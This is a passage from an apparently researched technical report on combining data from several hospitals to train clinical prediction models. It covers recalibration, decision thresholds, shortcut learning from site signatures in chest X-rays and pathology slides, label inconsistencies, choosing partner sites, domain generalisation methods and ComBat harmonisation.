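A hospital can often correct a shared model's predicted risks without retraining the model, though this recalibration does not change its AUC. In the eICU study, Johnson and colleagues recalibrated the shared model by fitting two numbers, one that shifts all of its predictions up or down and one that spreads them out or pulls them together. The adjustment changes the predicted odds of death (the risk divided by one minus the risk). If the odds at a new hospital are half what the model predicts, a predicted risk of 50% becomes 33% and one of 20% becomes 11%.

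Fitting two numbers takes far less data than training a model, but small hospitals may not have even that much. At the rate in Cao's training data, 200 heart operations would include only about four cases of the most severe kidney injury. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* reports that predictions can be inaccurate at a small medical centre even when it belongs to the same system as a large one. It suggests that small centres supplement their data with records from affiliated hospitals or artificially generated ones so that they can recalibrate. Cao and colleagues found that their multi-hospital models were generally well calibrated overall, but they did not check individual hospitals, and overestimates at one hospital can cancel underestimates at another in the overall result.

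Changing the decision threshold is another simple adjustment. In *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022) compared it with fine-tuning at four NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals in England. Their neural networks screened emergency patients for COVID-19 using blood tests and vital signs. They tested models trained at one trust on patients at another, either unchanged, with a threshold reset on local patients, or fine-tuned on half of the local training data. They chose every threshold aiming to find 85% of infected patients. The table's figures for outside models are averages over models from the other three trusts.

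| Trust | Infected patients in training data | AUC, outside model unchanged | AUC, outside model fine-tuned | AUC, own model | Infected patients found, old threshold | Infected patients found, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 556 | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 76% | 80% |
| Portsmouth | 1,182 | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 | 67% | 79% |
| Birmingham | 255 | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 71% | 88% |
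| Bedfordshire | 85 | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 | 86% | 86% |

The outside models ranked patients fairly well without changes, but at three trusts their thresholds missed too many infections. At Portsmouth, resetting the threshold found 12 more of every 100 infected patients but also raised more false alarms.

Fine-tuning improved the ranking at every trust. At the three larger trusts, the fine-tuned models scored slightly below local models, which had twice as much local training data. At Bedfordshire, which had the fewest cases, the fine-tuned models did better than the trust's own. Outside data should help most where cases are few, but the test set there included only 29 infected patients, so the difference could easily be chance.

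The objection that fine-tuning may only teach a model local labelling habits matters less here, because virus tests supplied the labels for infected patients.

Yang and colleagues also trained a pooled model on data from all four trusts. At three of them, its AUC was lower than the average for outside models used unchanged. Their data preparation may have put the pooled model at a disadvantage. They rescaled each test set using that trust's own averages, as they had done with the training data for the single-trust models, but they had rescaled the pooled training data using averages over all the trusts. If creatinine was typically higher at one trust, an average patient there would have had an above-average value in the pooled training data but an average value in the test set.

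More recent work also supports local adaptation. Hur and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a small number of labelled patients helped models adapt to a new database, even one in another language. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* studied two community hospitals and five academic ones. Training across all seven raised AUC by about 0.04 for both types, and fine-tuning on hospitals of the same type helped at six of the seven. But as the researchers fine-tuned on more community hospital data, performance at the academic hospitals consistently fell. A group that lets each member fine-tune the shared model therefore needs to keep the original for new members.

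Hospitals need to test a threshold on different patients from those used to choose it. In the antibiotic study, one threshold flagged urine samples from hospital inpatients as suitable for a narrower treatment. It flagged 55% of the samples in which the antibiotic ceftriaxone would have worked, and 95% of its flags were correct. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues chose and tested that threshold on the same samples, so it may do worse on new ones. They say the models need independent tests of both calibration and thresholds before clinical use.

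Adaptation also takes staff and computing power, as *Opportunities and Challenges in Using National EHR Networks for AI* points out, and hospitals may have to repeat it. When Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues trained on earlier patients and tested on later ones at the same centre, AUC was about 0.04 lower than with a random split, which is about as much as the seven hospitals gained by training together.

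## When does adding another institution's data make a model worse?

Adding another institution's data is most likely to make a model worse when the disease is much more common at one institution than at the other. The model can then learn to recognise the institution and treat it as evidence of disease. Inconsistent labels can also make the model worse, because it may learn a mixture of labelling practices that suits neither institution. Participating institutions can often correct part of the problem by resetting the decision threshold. At a new institution, the model may also rank patients less accurately, which a new threshold can't fix.

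### How pooling creates a shortcut

Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients are ill at hospital A and 10 of 1,000 at hospital B. In the pooled data, 96.8% of the ill patients (300 of 310) but only 41.4% of the healthy ones (700 of 1,690) come from A. A model that gave every image from A the same high score and every image from B the same low score would have an AUC of 0.5 + (0.968 − 0.414)/2, or about 0.78, on the pooled data. Its AUC within either hospital would be 0.5, because it wouldn't be detecting any disease.

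Ordinary training leads a model to use this information because it lowers the average error. It also makes the predicted risks more accurate at A and B. The odds of illness are 300 to 700 at A and 10 to 990 at B, so they are about 42 times as high at A. Suppose a shadow on the lung is ten times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. The shadow multiplies the odds of illness by ten, so a patient who has it has an 81% risk of illness at A and a 9% risk at B.

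The pooled model can do worse at a hospital C that owns both makes of scanner, so that half its images look like A's and half like B's. If the choice of scanner there has nothing to do with illness, the model still multiplies the odds by 42 for every image that looks like A's. In the earlier artefact example, the disease signal alone gives an AUC of 0.92, and adding this irrelevant factor would lower it to 0.84 at C. A model trained only at A would keep its 0.92, provided the scanners don't affect the disease signal. If all of C's images looked like A's, the pooled model would rank them as well as before, but its predicted risks could be far too high.

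### Pneumonia at Mount Sinai and the NIH

Zech and colleagues demonstrated this problem with 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. They trained neural networks on the NIH images, the Mount Sinai images or both, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. But most parts of the image were enough to identify the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each sufficient to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

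Pneumonia labels were almost 30 times as common at Mount Sinai as at the NIH, so ranking the combined test images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The table shows the AUCs of the trained models.

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests combined | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

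Much of the pooled model's AUC of 0.931 on new images from its two training hospitals came from telling the hospitals apart. Within the individual hospitals, it scored only 0.733 and 0.805. Its AUC of 0.815 at Indiana was therefore no worse than at either training hospital, although Zech and colleagues present the drop from 0.931 as a failure to generalise.

The pooled model also did better at Indiana than either single-site model. Its AUC was 0.059 higher than the Mount Sinai model's and 0.090 higher than the NIH model's. This is weak evidence for pooling, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (0.745 to 0.885 for the pooled model and 0.674 to 0.838 for the Mount Sinai model). The pooled model also had more training images. Pooling made little difference at the participating hospitals, where AUC rose by 0.003 at Mount Sinai and fell by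 0.017 at the NIH.

Zech and colleagues then ran an experiment that varied only the prevalence at each hospital. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept overall prevalence at 5% while changing how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Prevalence at the NIH | Prevalence at Mount Sinai | AUC, both hospitals combined | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
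| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the two prevalences moved apart, the models scored higher on the combined test and lower at Indiana, as we would expect if they were using the hospital as a shortcut. Each Indiana figure has a margin of error of about 0.09, so the size of the harm is uncertain, but all four groups with unequal prevalences did worse there than the group with equal prevalences.

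The main pooled model scored 0.815 at Indiana despite an even larger gap in prevalence than in the 9% and 1% groups. It was trained on about 16 times as many pneumonia images as each of these experimental models, and the extra images may have outweighed the harm from the shortcut.

A model trained at a single hospital can have the same problem. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department used different makes of portable scanner, and a network told their images apart without error. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% of portable X-rays, against 32.8% in the emergency department), so a model trained only on Mount Sinai's data could have used the scanner as a shortcut.

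### How often does a second hospital do harm?

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *When More is Less*. They used the four chest X-ray collections that Rafferty and Rajan studied, from Boston, Stanford, the NIH and Spain. For each of nine labels (seven diseases, "any of these diseases" and "no finding"), they started with each collection in turn and added each of the other three, which made 108 settings. They tested every model on new images from both hospitals in the pair. This should have favoured the pooled models, because only they had seen training images from the second hospital.

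Compton and colleagues judged the models by worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Each pair of hospitals gives four groups (the ill and the healthy at each hospital). A model with accuracies of 95%, 90%, 85% and 20% on the four groups therefore scores 20%.

Adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 settings (43%). In a size-matched comparison, the share was 51%, so the extra images had offset some of the harm.

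A shortcut leaves a recognisable pattern in the four groups. A model that predicts illness at the high-prevalence hospital and health at the other will be right more often about ill patients at the first and healthy patients at the second, and wrong more often about everyone else. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 declines. A model that got better at recognising the disease itself wouldn't be expected to become less accurate for any group.

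For most diseases, adding a hospital did more harm when the disease was rare there compared with the original hospital. Adding the NIH images lowered worst-group accuracy in 59% of settings, compared with 33% for the Boston images. A second hospital almost always helped models detect an enlarged heart but usually made them worse at detecting pneumonia, although the prevalence of both varied widely. Compton and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on which hospital an image came from when the disease is hard to see. Results from hospital records are also mixed. In one set of tests by Shen and colleagues, adding the same hospital's data raised AUC by 0.08 at one hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at another.

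Cropping the images would not remove the shortcut. A network given only the central 8 by 8 pixels of each X-ray correctly identified which of four collections the image came from 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Is the threshold to blame?

Worst-group accuracy depends on the decision threshold, so it can fall even when a model ranks patients as well as before. In the lung shadow example, the predicted risk was 81% at hospital A and 9% at hospital B. With a 50% threshold, the model would flag the patient at A and miss the one at B. Its ranking within each hospital could still be excellent, and a lower threshold at B would solve the problem.

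Compton and colleagues chose worst-group accuracy partly because AUC doesn't show whether one threshold suits both hospitals. Their results suggest that thresholds explain part of the harm. The median worst-group accuracy was 36% for an enlarged heart and 16% for pneumonia, both worse than a coin toss. A model can rank patients reasonably well and still score that badly in one group if the threshold is far too high for that group. In Zech and colleagues' data, pooling hardly changed the AUC within either hospital, even though prevalence differed greatly between them.

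Other studies confirm that thresholds can fail badly even when a model still ranks cases well. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), a model trained on NIH images detected 42.4% of the cases of fluid in the lungs at the NIH but 0.8% at Stanford, where its AUC for this condition was still above 0.82. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when comparing racial groups within a hospital. Of 117 chest X-ray models, none had a significant difference in AUC between the groups at either of two hospitals. But at a shared threshold, the false alarm rate differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other.

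Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, argue that shortcuts are fundamentally a calibration problem. They trained a network to detect a collapsed lung in data where 75% of the ill patients and 25% of the healthy ones had a chest drain. They tested it on ill patients without drains and healthy patients with them. The AUC was 0.23, so the network usually gave the healthy patient the higher score. Recalibrating its scores separately for patients with and without drains, to a common prevalence, raised the AUC to 0.73. The network had therefore learned real signs of disease, but the drain had outweighed them. The test sets contained only 100 images, so these figures are imprecise.

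The same correction could be applied to hospitals. At a common prevalence of 10%, the risks of 81% at A and 9% at B both become 53%, because the shadow is equally strong evidence at each. This works because the prevalences at A and B are known, but it doesn't show how the model has handled hospital C's mixture of scanners.

Resetting a threshold also can't restore lost ranking ability. In a glaucoma study, Rahman and colleagues took models trained on one dataset and reset their thresholds using 10% of the images from another. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of ill and healthy patients classified correctly, rose only from 0.616 to 0.639, compared with about 0.85 on the original dataset.

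A mammography study shows that added data can lower AUC even at a participating site. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) began with images from a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador. They then added only abnormal cases from two other collections, one of scanned films and one of digital images from China, so the source of an added image was enough to predict its label.

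The AUC on new images from the programme fell from 0.737 to 0.640 when the scanned films were added to the training data, 0.644 with the Chinese images and 0.620 with both. A model using the same image features could identify the source of an image almost perfectly. The classifier may have used the source as a shortcut for recognising abnormal images, but that may not be the whole explanation. Each training batch had a fixed number of abnormal images, so the outside cases probably displaced many of the programme's own, which were subtler. The study didn't test whether adding normal images from the same outside sources would have prevented the drop in AUC.

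Compton and colleagues' 43% is therefore best read as the share of settings in which pooling did harm at an unadjusted threshold. It probably overstates how often pooling makes a model worse at ranking patients. But a hospital that installs a pooled model without checking the threshold can still miss more cases as a result.

### Why balancing prevalence helps only sometimes

An obvious remedy is to give both hospitals the same prevalence in the training data. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding healthy cases from the hospital with the lower prevalence. Balancing improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 settings where adding a hospital had done harm, but training on the balanced pair was better than training on the original hospital alone in only 33 of those. Across all 108 settings, the number in which training on two hospitals was worse than training on one fell from 47 to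 21.

Balancing can waste a lot of data. To match A's 30% prevalence, hospital B would keep its 10 ill patients and only 23 of its 990 healthy ones. It would then contribute 33 cases to a training set of 1,033, too few to add much variety. This probably explains why balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of the 61 settings where ordinary pooling had helped. When Compton and colleagues kept the training sets the same size, balancing did harm in 16% of all settings instead of 27%. Weighting cases differently would avoid discarding any, but they didn't test this.

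Balancing can also leave some of the shortcut in place. Suppose an image is one unit brighter if the patient is ill and one unit brighter if it comes from hospital A. An image with a brightness of 1 shows either a healthy patient at A or an ill patient at B. If the hospitals supply equal numbers of patients and both have a prevalence of 30%, then 30% of these images show ill patients. With the real prevalences of 30% at A and 1% at B, only about 1% do.

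In this example, a model that can identify the hospital with certainty gets every diagnosis right. Otherwise, its diagnosis is a guess based on odds that balancing has changed. Compton and colleagues see a sign of this in their results for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, where balancing failed most often. The features learned by the atelectasis model identified the hospital 93% of the time, compared with 99% for the other diseases. The explanation remains tentative because it rests on a single case.

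Balancing seems to help most when prevalence differs greatly between institutions. Compton and colleagues found larger gains in those cases, and *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) reports a similar pattern for other shortcuts. Rebalancing was often among the better remedies when the spurious correlation was strong, but remedies of all kinds tended to help little when it was moderate.

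### Hospital signatures in pathology slides

Pathology has the same problem because hospitals prepare, stain and scan tissue differently. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives an example using two hospitals from the Camelyon17 data, one with pinkish slides and one with more purple slides. If one hospital mainly examined healthy people and the other mainly treated cancer, a model could use the colour to predict cancer.

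In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) measured how well a network could identify the institution a slide came from. They used The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of more than 20,000 slides from many institutions. For six types of cancer, the average AUC was between 0.964 and 0.998. Standardising the stain colours reduced it only modestly, and it stayed above 0.85 for every cancer.

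Howard and colleagues then trained models to predict 58 characteristics of the patients and tumours, including cancer stage, gene mutations and survival. They tested each model with standard cross-validation and with a stricter version that never split an institution's slides between the training and test data.

AUC was 0.069 lower on average in the stricter test. Of the 56 characteristics that seemed predictable in the standard test, 20 no longer were. Results hardly changed for characteristics with a clear basis in the tissue, such as tumour grade. But the AUC for predicting ancestry from breast cancer slides fell from 0.798 to 0.507, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

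Institutions serve different populations, so a model can infer ancestry from the look of an institution's slides. Among the institutions that contributed breast cancer slides, only the University of Chicago had mostly patients of African ancestry. Models trained partly on Chicago's slides wrongly assigned African ancestry to its patients of European ancestry more often than models trained without those slides, although this test included only three such patients.

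A network can pick up these signatures without being trained to recognise institutions. In *Biased data, biased AI*, the features of a network trained to classify cancer types were enough to identify, with over 86% accuracy, which of more than 140 institutions had supplied a slide.

Howard and colleagues didn't compare pooled models with single-institution ones, so their results show inflated test scores, not harm from pooling itself.

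### When hospitals label differently

Recorded prevalence can differ between hospitals just because they label cases differently. Zech and colleagues' labelling program for Mount Sinai counted a report as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the NIH's. This may explain part of the difference in prevalence. If so, balancing the recorded prevalences would leave the true ones unequal.

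Labelling programs also make mistakes. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a Boston report that found nothing to suggest pneumonia, but the program labelled it as pneumonia. They add that the Stanford collection keeps uncertain findings as a separate category, while the NIH collection often turns them into a yes or no.

Cohen and colleagues compared the NIH's pneumonia labels with later labels for the same images and found an F1 score of just 10%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of positive labels that are correct and the share of true cases that are labeled positive. They also trained a model on all their collections together, which did better than almost all the single-collection models, but pneumonia at the NIH was an exception.

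Cohen and colleagues trained a network with a separate output for each disease in each collection, and added a penalty that pushed the outputs for the same disease together. The outputs for some labels, including mass, nodule and fibrosis, stayed apart despite the penalty. This suggests that the same word meant different things in different collections. They recommend including the source in a prediction's name, as in "NIH Pneumonia".

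When two hospitals' labels conflict, as in Zhu and colleagues' example, a model can match both only by recognising which hospital each case came from. Removing all information about the hospital would therefore lower the model's measured accuracy, even if it made the model more useful elsewhere.

One alternative is to model each hospital's labelling habits directly. *Deep EM with Hierarchical Latent Label Modelling for Multi-Site Prostate Lesion Segmentation* estimates, for each hospital, the chance that its radiologists mark a point inside the true lesion and the chance that they leave a point outside it unmarked. A hospital whose radiologists draw generous margins would score high on the first and lower on the second.

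Inconsistent outlines don't always cancel the benefit of pooling. *Mask-HybridGNet* (2026) tested a model that outlines the pubic symphysis, the joint at the front of the pelvis, on images from several centres. The model's Dice score on one collection was 0.353 when it was trained on a single other collection, and 0.823 when it was trained on pooled data from multiple centres. The model always draws a closed outline, which limits the damage from inconsistent labels. A standard network, nnU-Net, was much more sensitive to inconsistent labels when trained on the pooled data.

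## Can the choice of sites or of training method get more out of pooled data?

The choice of sites and the training method can each raise accuracy, but neither does so reliably. Depending on the partner, pooling can raise a hospital's AUC by several hundredths or lower it, and researchers have found only weak ways to predict which partners will help. Training methods that use site labels have rarely beaten ordinary training consistently across tests. In imaging, augmentation that imitates differences in equipment has a better record than these methods.

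### Choosing partner hospitals

Shen and colleagues studied the choice of partners at 12 hospitals in eICU, the US intensive care database. Their models predicted death from the first day's data, with 1,500 stays from each hospital for training and 400 for testing. They compared three types of model and ran every experiment 25 times, so they trained more than 28,000 models.

One study took each of 12 hospitals in turn and added training data from one of the other 11 at a time, which gave 132 combinations. With logistic regression, the change in AUC at the original hospital ranged from −0.023 to +0.079 and averaged about +0.015. AUC fell in 23 of the 132 cases. Each addition also doubled the number of training cases, so these figures combine the effect of a new source with the effect of more data.

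Some hospitals gained much more than others. One hospital's AUC rose by an average of 0.039 across its 11 possible partners, and another's rose by 0.001. One partner's records lowered AUC at eight of the other 11 hospitals. Many of the smaller changes may be due to chance, because 5% to 10% of patients died at most of the hospitals, so a test set of 400 contained only 20 to 40 deaths.

A hospital can't try every partner without first obtaining every partner's records, so Shen and colleagues looked for a measure that needs only a small sample. They trained a classifier to tell a candidate hospital's patients from the original hospital's. For each of the candidate's patients, the classifier estimates the probability that the patient came from the candidate, and the score is the average of these probabilities. It is about 0.5 if the two groups look alike and close to 1 if they are easy to tell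 apart. Scores based on 100 records had a correlation of 0.97 with scores based on 2,000.

The score only weakly predicted how well models transfer. Its correlation with the change in AUC when a model trained at the candidate hospital replaced the local one was −0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. Differences in patients' age, sex and race, or in death rates within those groups, did worse, with no significant relationship to the loss in AUC. The score would probably be useless for chest X-rays, because hospitals are so easy to identify from them that nearly every candidate would score close to 1.

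Shen and colleagues then used the score to choose three partners at once. At one hospital, a model trained on all the local data had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three nearest hospitals raised it to 0.855, adding data from the three farthest lowered it to 0.826, and adding a mixture from all the hospitals left it at 0.842. These results fit their proof that adding a source far enough from the target moves the training data away from the target.

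The results for single partners support the score less. Adding one of those three nearest hospitals alone lowered AUC by 0.023, the largest drop among all 132 combinations, while adding one of the three farthest alone raised it by 0.020. The success of the nearest three may therefore be partly due to chance.

A more direct check is to test the candidate's model on local patients, which doesn't require hospitals to exchange records. The model's performance had a correlation of 0.47 with the benefit of adding the candidate's records. Part of this correlation arises because both figures are differences from the AUC of the local hospital's own model. If that model is weak, every candidate looks good on both.

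Geographic distance can also be a poor guide to which data to add. In a test on US census data, Shen and colleagues predicted the income level of people in South Dakota. Adding data on 12,000 Californians to data on 4,000 South Dakotans lowered accuracy by about 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points for four of the five model types. But data from Louisiana helped as much as data from a mixture of states near South Dakota.

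Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, used the same score to try to improve accuracy for patients of a particular race. They again used 12 eICU hospitals, starting with 1,000 training cases at each and then adding as many as 1,000 patients of that race from another hospital. The score had no significant relationship with the change in accuracy. Choosing the hospital with the most patients of that race, or the highest proportion of them, didn't reliably help either.

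Accuracy did correlate with the gap between the share of patients a model predicted to have the outcome and the share who had it. Part of this correlation is arithmetic. If a model predicts the outcome for 4% of patients and 10% have it, the model must be wrong about at least 6% of patients. The gap is also awkward to use for choosing partners, because a hospital has to train a model on each candidate's data before measuring the gap.

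Tan and colleagues conclude that choosing a good source matters more than recalibrating the model afterwards, and that doing both generally works best. Without recalibration, the best source raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 points for Black patients and 2.3 for White patients. But Tan and colleagues seem to have identified the best source from the test results, so a hospital choosing in advance should expect a smaller gain.

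Recalibration also helped some groups and harmed others. With the worst source, it turned an average loss of 3.4 points for White patients into a gain of 1.2. The loss grew from 4.1 to 5.9 points for Black patients and from 3.4 to 13.0 for patients in the "other" category. Tan and colleagues appear to have fitted one correction to all patients, most of whom were White, which may explain the difference.

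### Training methods that use site labels

Domain generalisation methods mostly change the quantity that a model minimises in training. Let L₁ to L_k be the model's average errors at the k training sites, measured by a loss function. If every site counts equally, ordinary training minimises their mean. Three well-known alternatives minimise the following:

- GroupDRO: max(L₁, …, L_k)
- VREx: mean(L) + λ · variance(L)
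- CORAL: mean(L) + γ · Σ (‖μ_A − μ_B‖ + ‖C_A − C_B‖), summed over all pairs of sites A and B

GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss at the worst training site, which is close to what Dwork and colleagues' guarantee for new sites requires. It gives each site a weight, which grows faster at sites with larger losses. If two hospitals started with equal weights and their losses stayed at 0.2 and 0.6, the second hospital's weight would reach 60% after 100 updates with a typical setting.

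VREx (variance risk extrapolation) penalises unequal losses, and λ sets the size of the penalty. CORAL (correlation alignment) compares the features a network extracts from each case. μ_A is the average of these features at site A, and C_A is their covariance matrix, which describes how they vary together. CORAL's penalty is small when the features are distributed similarly at every site.

Suppose one model has losses of 0.2 and 0.6 at two hospitals, and another has a loss of 0.5 at both. Ordinary training selects the first, because its mean loss is 0.4 rather than 0.5. GroupDRO selects the second, because its largest loss is 0.5 rather than 0.6. VREx with λ = 10 also selects the second, because it adds 10 times the variance of the losses to their mean, so the first model scores 0.4 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.8 and the second scores 0.5.

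The penalty can also lead to a worse model. Suppose the second hospital's patients are harder to diagnose, and no model can achieve a loss below 0.6 there. A model with a loss of 0.6 at both hospitals has a VREx score of 0.6, which is better than 0.8. VREx would select this model even though it is worse at the first hospital and no better at the second. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues more generally that penalties can raise the training error so much that the model does worse at both old and new sites. It proposes applying the penalty only where doing so doesn't raise the training error.

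CORAL works less well when prevalence differs between sites, as it did for kidney injury in the intensive care data. A feature that equalled 1 for every patient with kidney injury and 0 for everyone else would average 0.19 in Amsterdam and 0.42 in Boston. CORAL would penalise that difference, even though the feature predicts kidney injury perfectly at both sites.

### DomainBed

The comparison in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) lowered expectations for these methods. Earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings, so their results were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test system, DomainBed, and used it to run the same tests on ordinary training and eight alternatives, across seven image collections, none of them medical. Each test left one domain out of training, such as all the sketches in a collection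 that also had photographs and cartoons. They tried 20 random settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks.

Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the left-out domains. CORAL did best, with 67.2%, while invariant risk minimisation scored 66.0% and GroupDRO 65.5%. Ordinary training also beat the best previously published results on four standard collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning were the reasons.

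Part of the difficulty is choosing a method's settings, such as λ, without data from the new site. One of the seven collections contains handwritten digits in two classes, coloured so that the link between colour and class varies between domains. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using held-out images from the training domains, invariant risk minimisation scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%, both close to guessing. When they used images from the test domain instead, the scores were 70.2% and 58.5%, so choosing by accuracy on the training domains had missed better settings.

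A group of hospitals would face the same problem. In the artefact example, the model that used the artefact was more accurate at its own hospital, so a hospital choosing between models by internal testing would reject the more robust one.

### The same methods on hospital records

Rockenschaub and colleagues tested GroupDRO, VREx, CORAL, MLDG and Fishr on the intensive care databases from Amsterdam, Bern, Boston and eICU. MLDG uses some of the training sites as practice test sites at each step, and Fishr favours models whose training updates vary in similar ways at every site. They left out each database in turn, trained on the other three and tested on the one left out. They did this for three outcomes, so each method had 12 tests. The table shows AUC for kidney injury at each left-out database and the mean over all 12 tests.

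| Method | Amsterdam | Bern | eICU | Boston | Mean of 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.786 |
| GroupDRO | 0.856 | 0.686 | 0.815 | 0.833 | 0.787 |
| CORAL | 0.851 | 0.713 | 0.723 | 0.822 | 0.779 |
| MLDG | 0.840 | 0.682 | 0.743 | 0.825 | 0.777 |
| VREx | 0.802 | 0.754 | 0.656 | 0.746 | 0.748 |
| Fishr | 0.699 | 0.730 | 0.636 | 0.696 | 0.675 |

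GroupDRO was the safest alternative to ordinary training. It was never significantly worse and was significantly better in two of its 12 tests. The significance threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), so chance alone would produce about one significant difference in 12 tests.

VREx produced the largest gain, raising AUC for kidney injury at Bern from 0.683 to 0.754, but it lowered AUC at the other three databases by 0.054 to 0.148. CORAL and Fishr also did better than ordinary training at Bern and worse elsewhere. This may be because Bern's kidney injury labels don't match the others. The three training databases would then have had more consistent labels when Bern was the test site, which suits methods that learn stable patterns. When Bern was a training site, the same methods may have discarded useful signals because those signals didn't hold at Bern. Rockenschaub and colleagues didn't test this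 explanation, and it doesn't account for the sepsis results, where VREx and Fishr did worse at all four databases.

Three training databases may also be too few. Rosenfeld and colleagues' theory suggests that invariant risk minimisation needs more sites than there are artefacts, and Rockenschaub and colleagues accept that more databases might help some of the methods. But ordinary training also benefits from more hospitals. Rockenschaub and colleagues cite two earlier studies of eICU's many hospitals, in which ordinary models already transferred so well that special methods could improve little on them.

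### Have newer methods changed the picture?

Newer benchmarks mostly match DomainBed's results. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found that no alternative objective was significantly better than ordinary training overall, and that several were worse in one of its two settings. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) ran 1,260 experiments on tumour images. Ordinary training with stain augmentation came first, narrowly ahead of the best special methods.

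Two papers report contrary results. *Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that invariant risk minimisation and VREx clearly improved on ordinary training for photographs of diabetic eye disease. *PhaseAT* (2026) reports a large gain on the Camelyon17 lymph-node slides. When models were trained on data from several hospitals, average accuracy at unseen hospitals was 77.9% with ordinary training, about 81% to 82% with other recent methods and 85.7% with PhaseAT.

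PhaseAT resembles data augmentation. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, and the phase of each wave gives its position. PhaseAT alters these phases during training and trains the model to keep its predictions stable. Its gain is therefore only weak evidence that methods relying on site labels alone would help.

Conventional augmentation can produce even larger gains on similar slides. In *MorphGen* (2025), models trained at a single hospital averaged 62.4% with ordinary training and 85.5% with augmentation added. The two papers may have prepared their data differently, so the 85.5% and 85.7% are not directly comparable. But a new method needs to beat ordinary training with good augmentation, not just ordinary training alone. Researchers may also tune the method they propose more carefully than its competitors.

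### Removing site differences before training

Statistical harmonisation corrects the data instead of changing the training method. ComBat, the best-known example, dates from 2007, when statisticians designed it for gene-expression data. Researchers now also use it to combine brain scans from different machines. It usually works on measurements taken from the scans, such as the volume of a brain region, and describes each one as

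value = overall average + effect of known patient traits + site shift + site scale × noise

ComBat estimates how much each site shifts and scales each measurement, then removes these effects. Estimates from small sites are unreliable, so it pulls the estimates for each measurement towards the site's average estimates across all measurements.

A real difference between patients can look like a difference between scanners. Suppose a brain region shrinks by 0.02 mL a year. Patients at hospital A have an average age of 50 and an average volume of 4.0 mL. Patients at hospital B have an average age of 70, so their true average is 3.6 mL, but B's scanner adds 0.2 mL and the recorded average is 3.8 mL. If researchers leave age out of the model, ComBat treats the 0.2 mL difference between the recorded averages as a site effect and removes it, so the 70-year-olds appear to have lost no volume.

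Including age solves the problem if the hospitals' age ranges overlap. Comparing patients of the same age shows that B's scanner reads 0.2 mL too high, and removing that error restores the true difference of 0.4 mL. If A has only younger patients and B only older ones, a model can't separate the effect of ageing from the scanner's error without further assumptions.

Disease causes a harder version of this problem. Suppose a disease shrinks the region by 1 mL and affects 40% of patients at A and 10% at B. The disease alone then makes the hospitals' averages differ by 0.3 mL, and a correction that leaves out the diagnosis removes that difference. Researchers can include the diagnosis when they correct the training data, but for a new patient the diagnosis is what the model has to predict. If they correct training and test patients together using everyone's diagnosis, information about the diagnoses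 leaks into the test data.

A hospital outside the group also needs its own correction before it can use the model. Researchers can estimate the shift and scale from a batch of unlabelled data from its patients, if the batch is large enough and representative. To test harmonisation fairly, they would leave a whole hospital out of training, estimate its correction without using its labels, and compare the model's performance there with that of a model trained on uncorrected data. Harmonisation can't fix differences in how hospitals label their data, because it changes only the inputs.

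## Does federated training give the same robustness as pooling?

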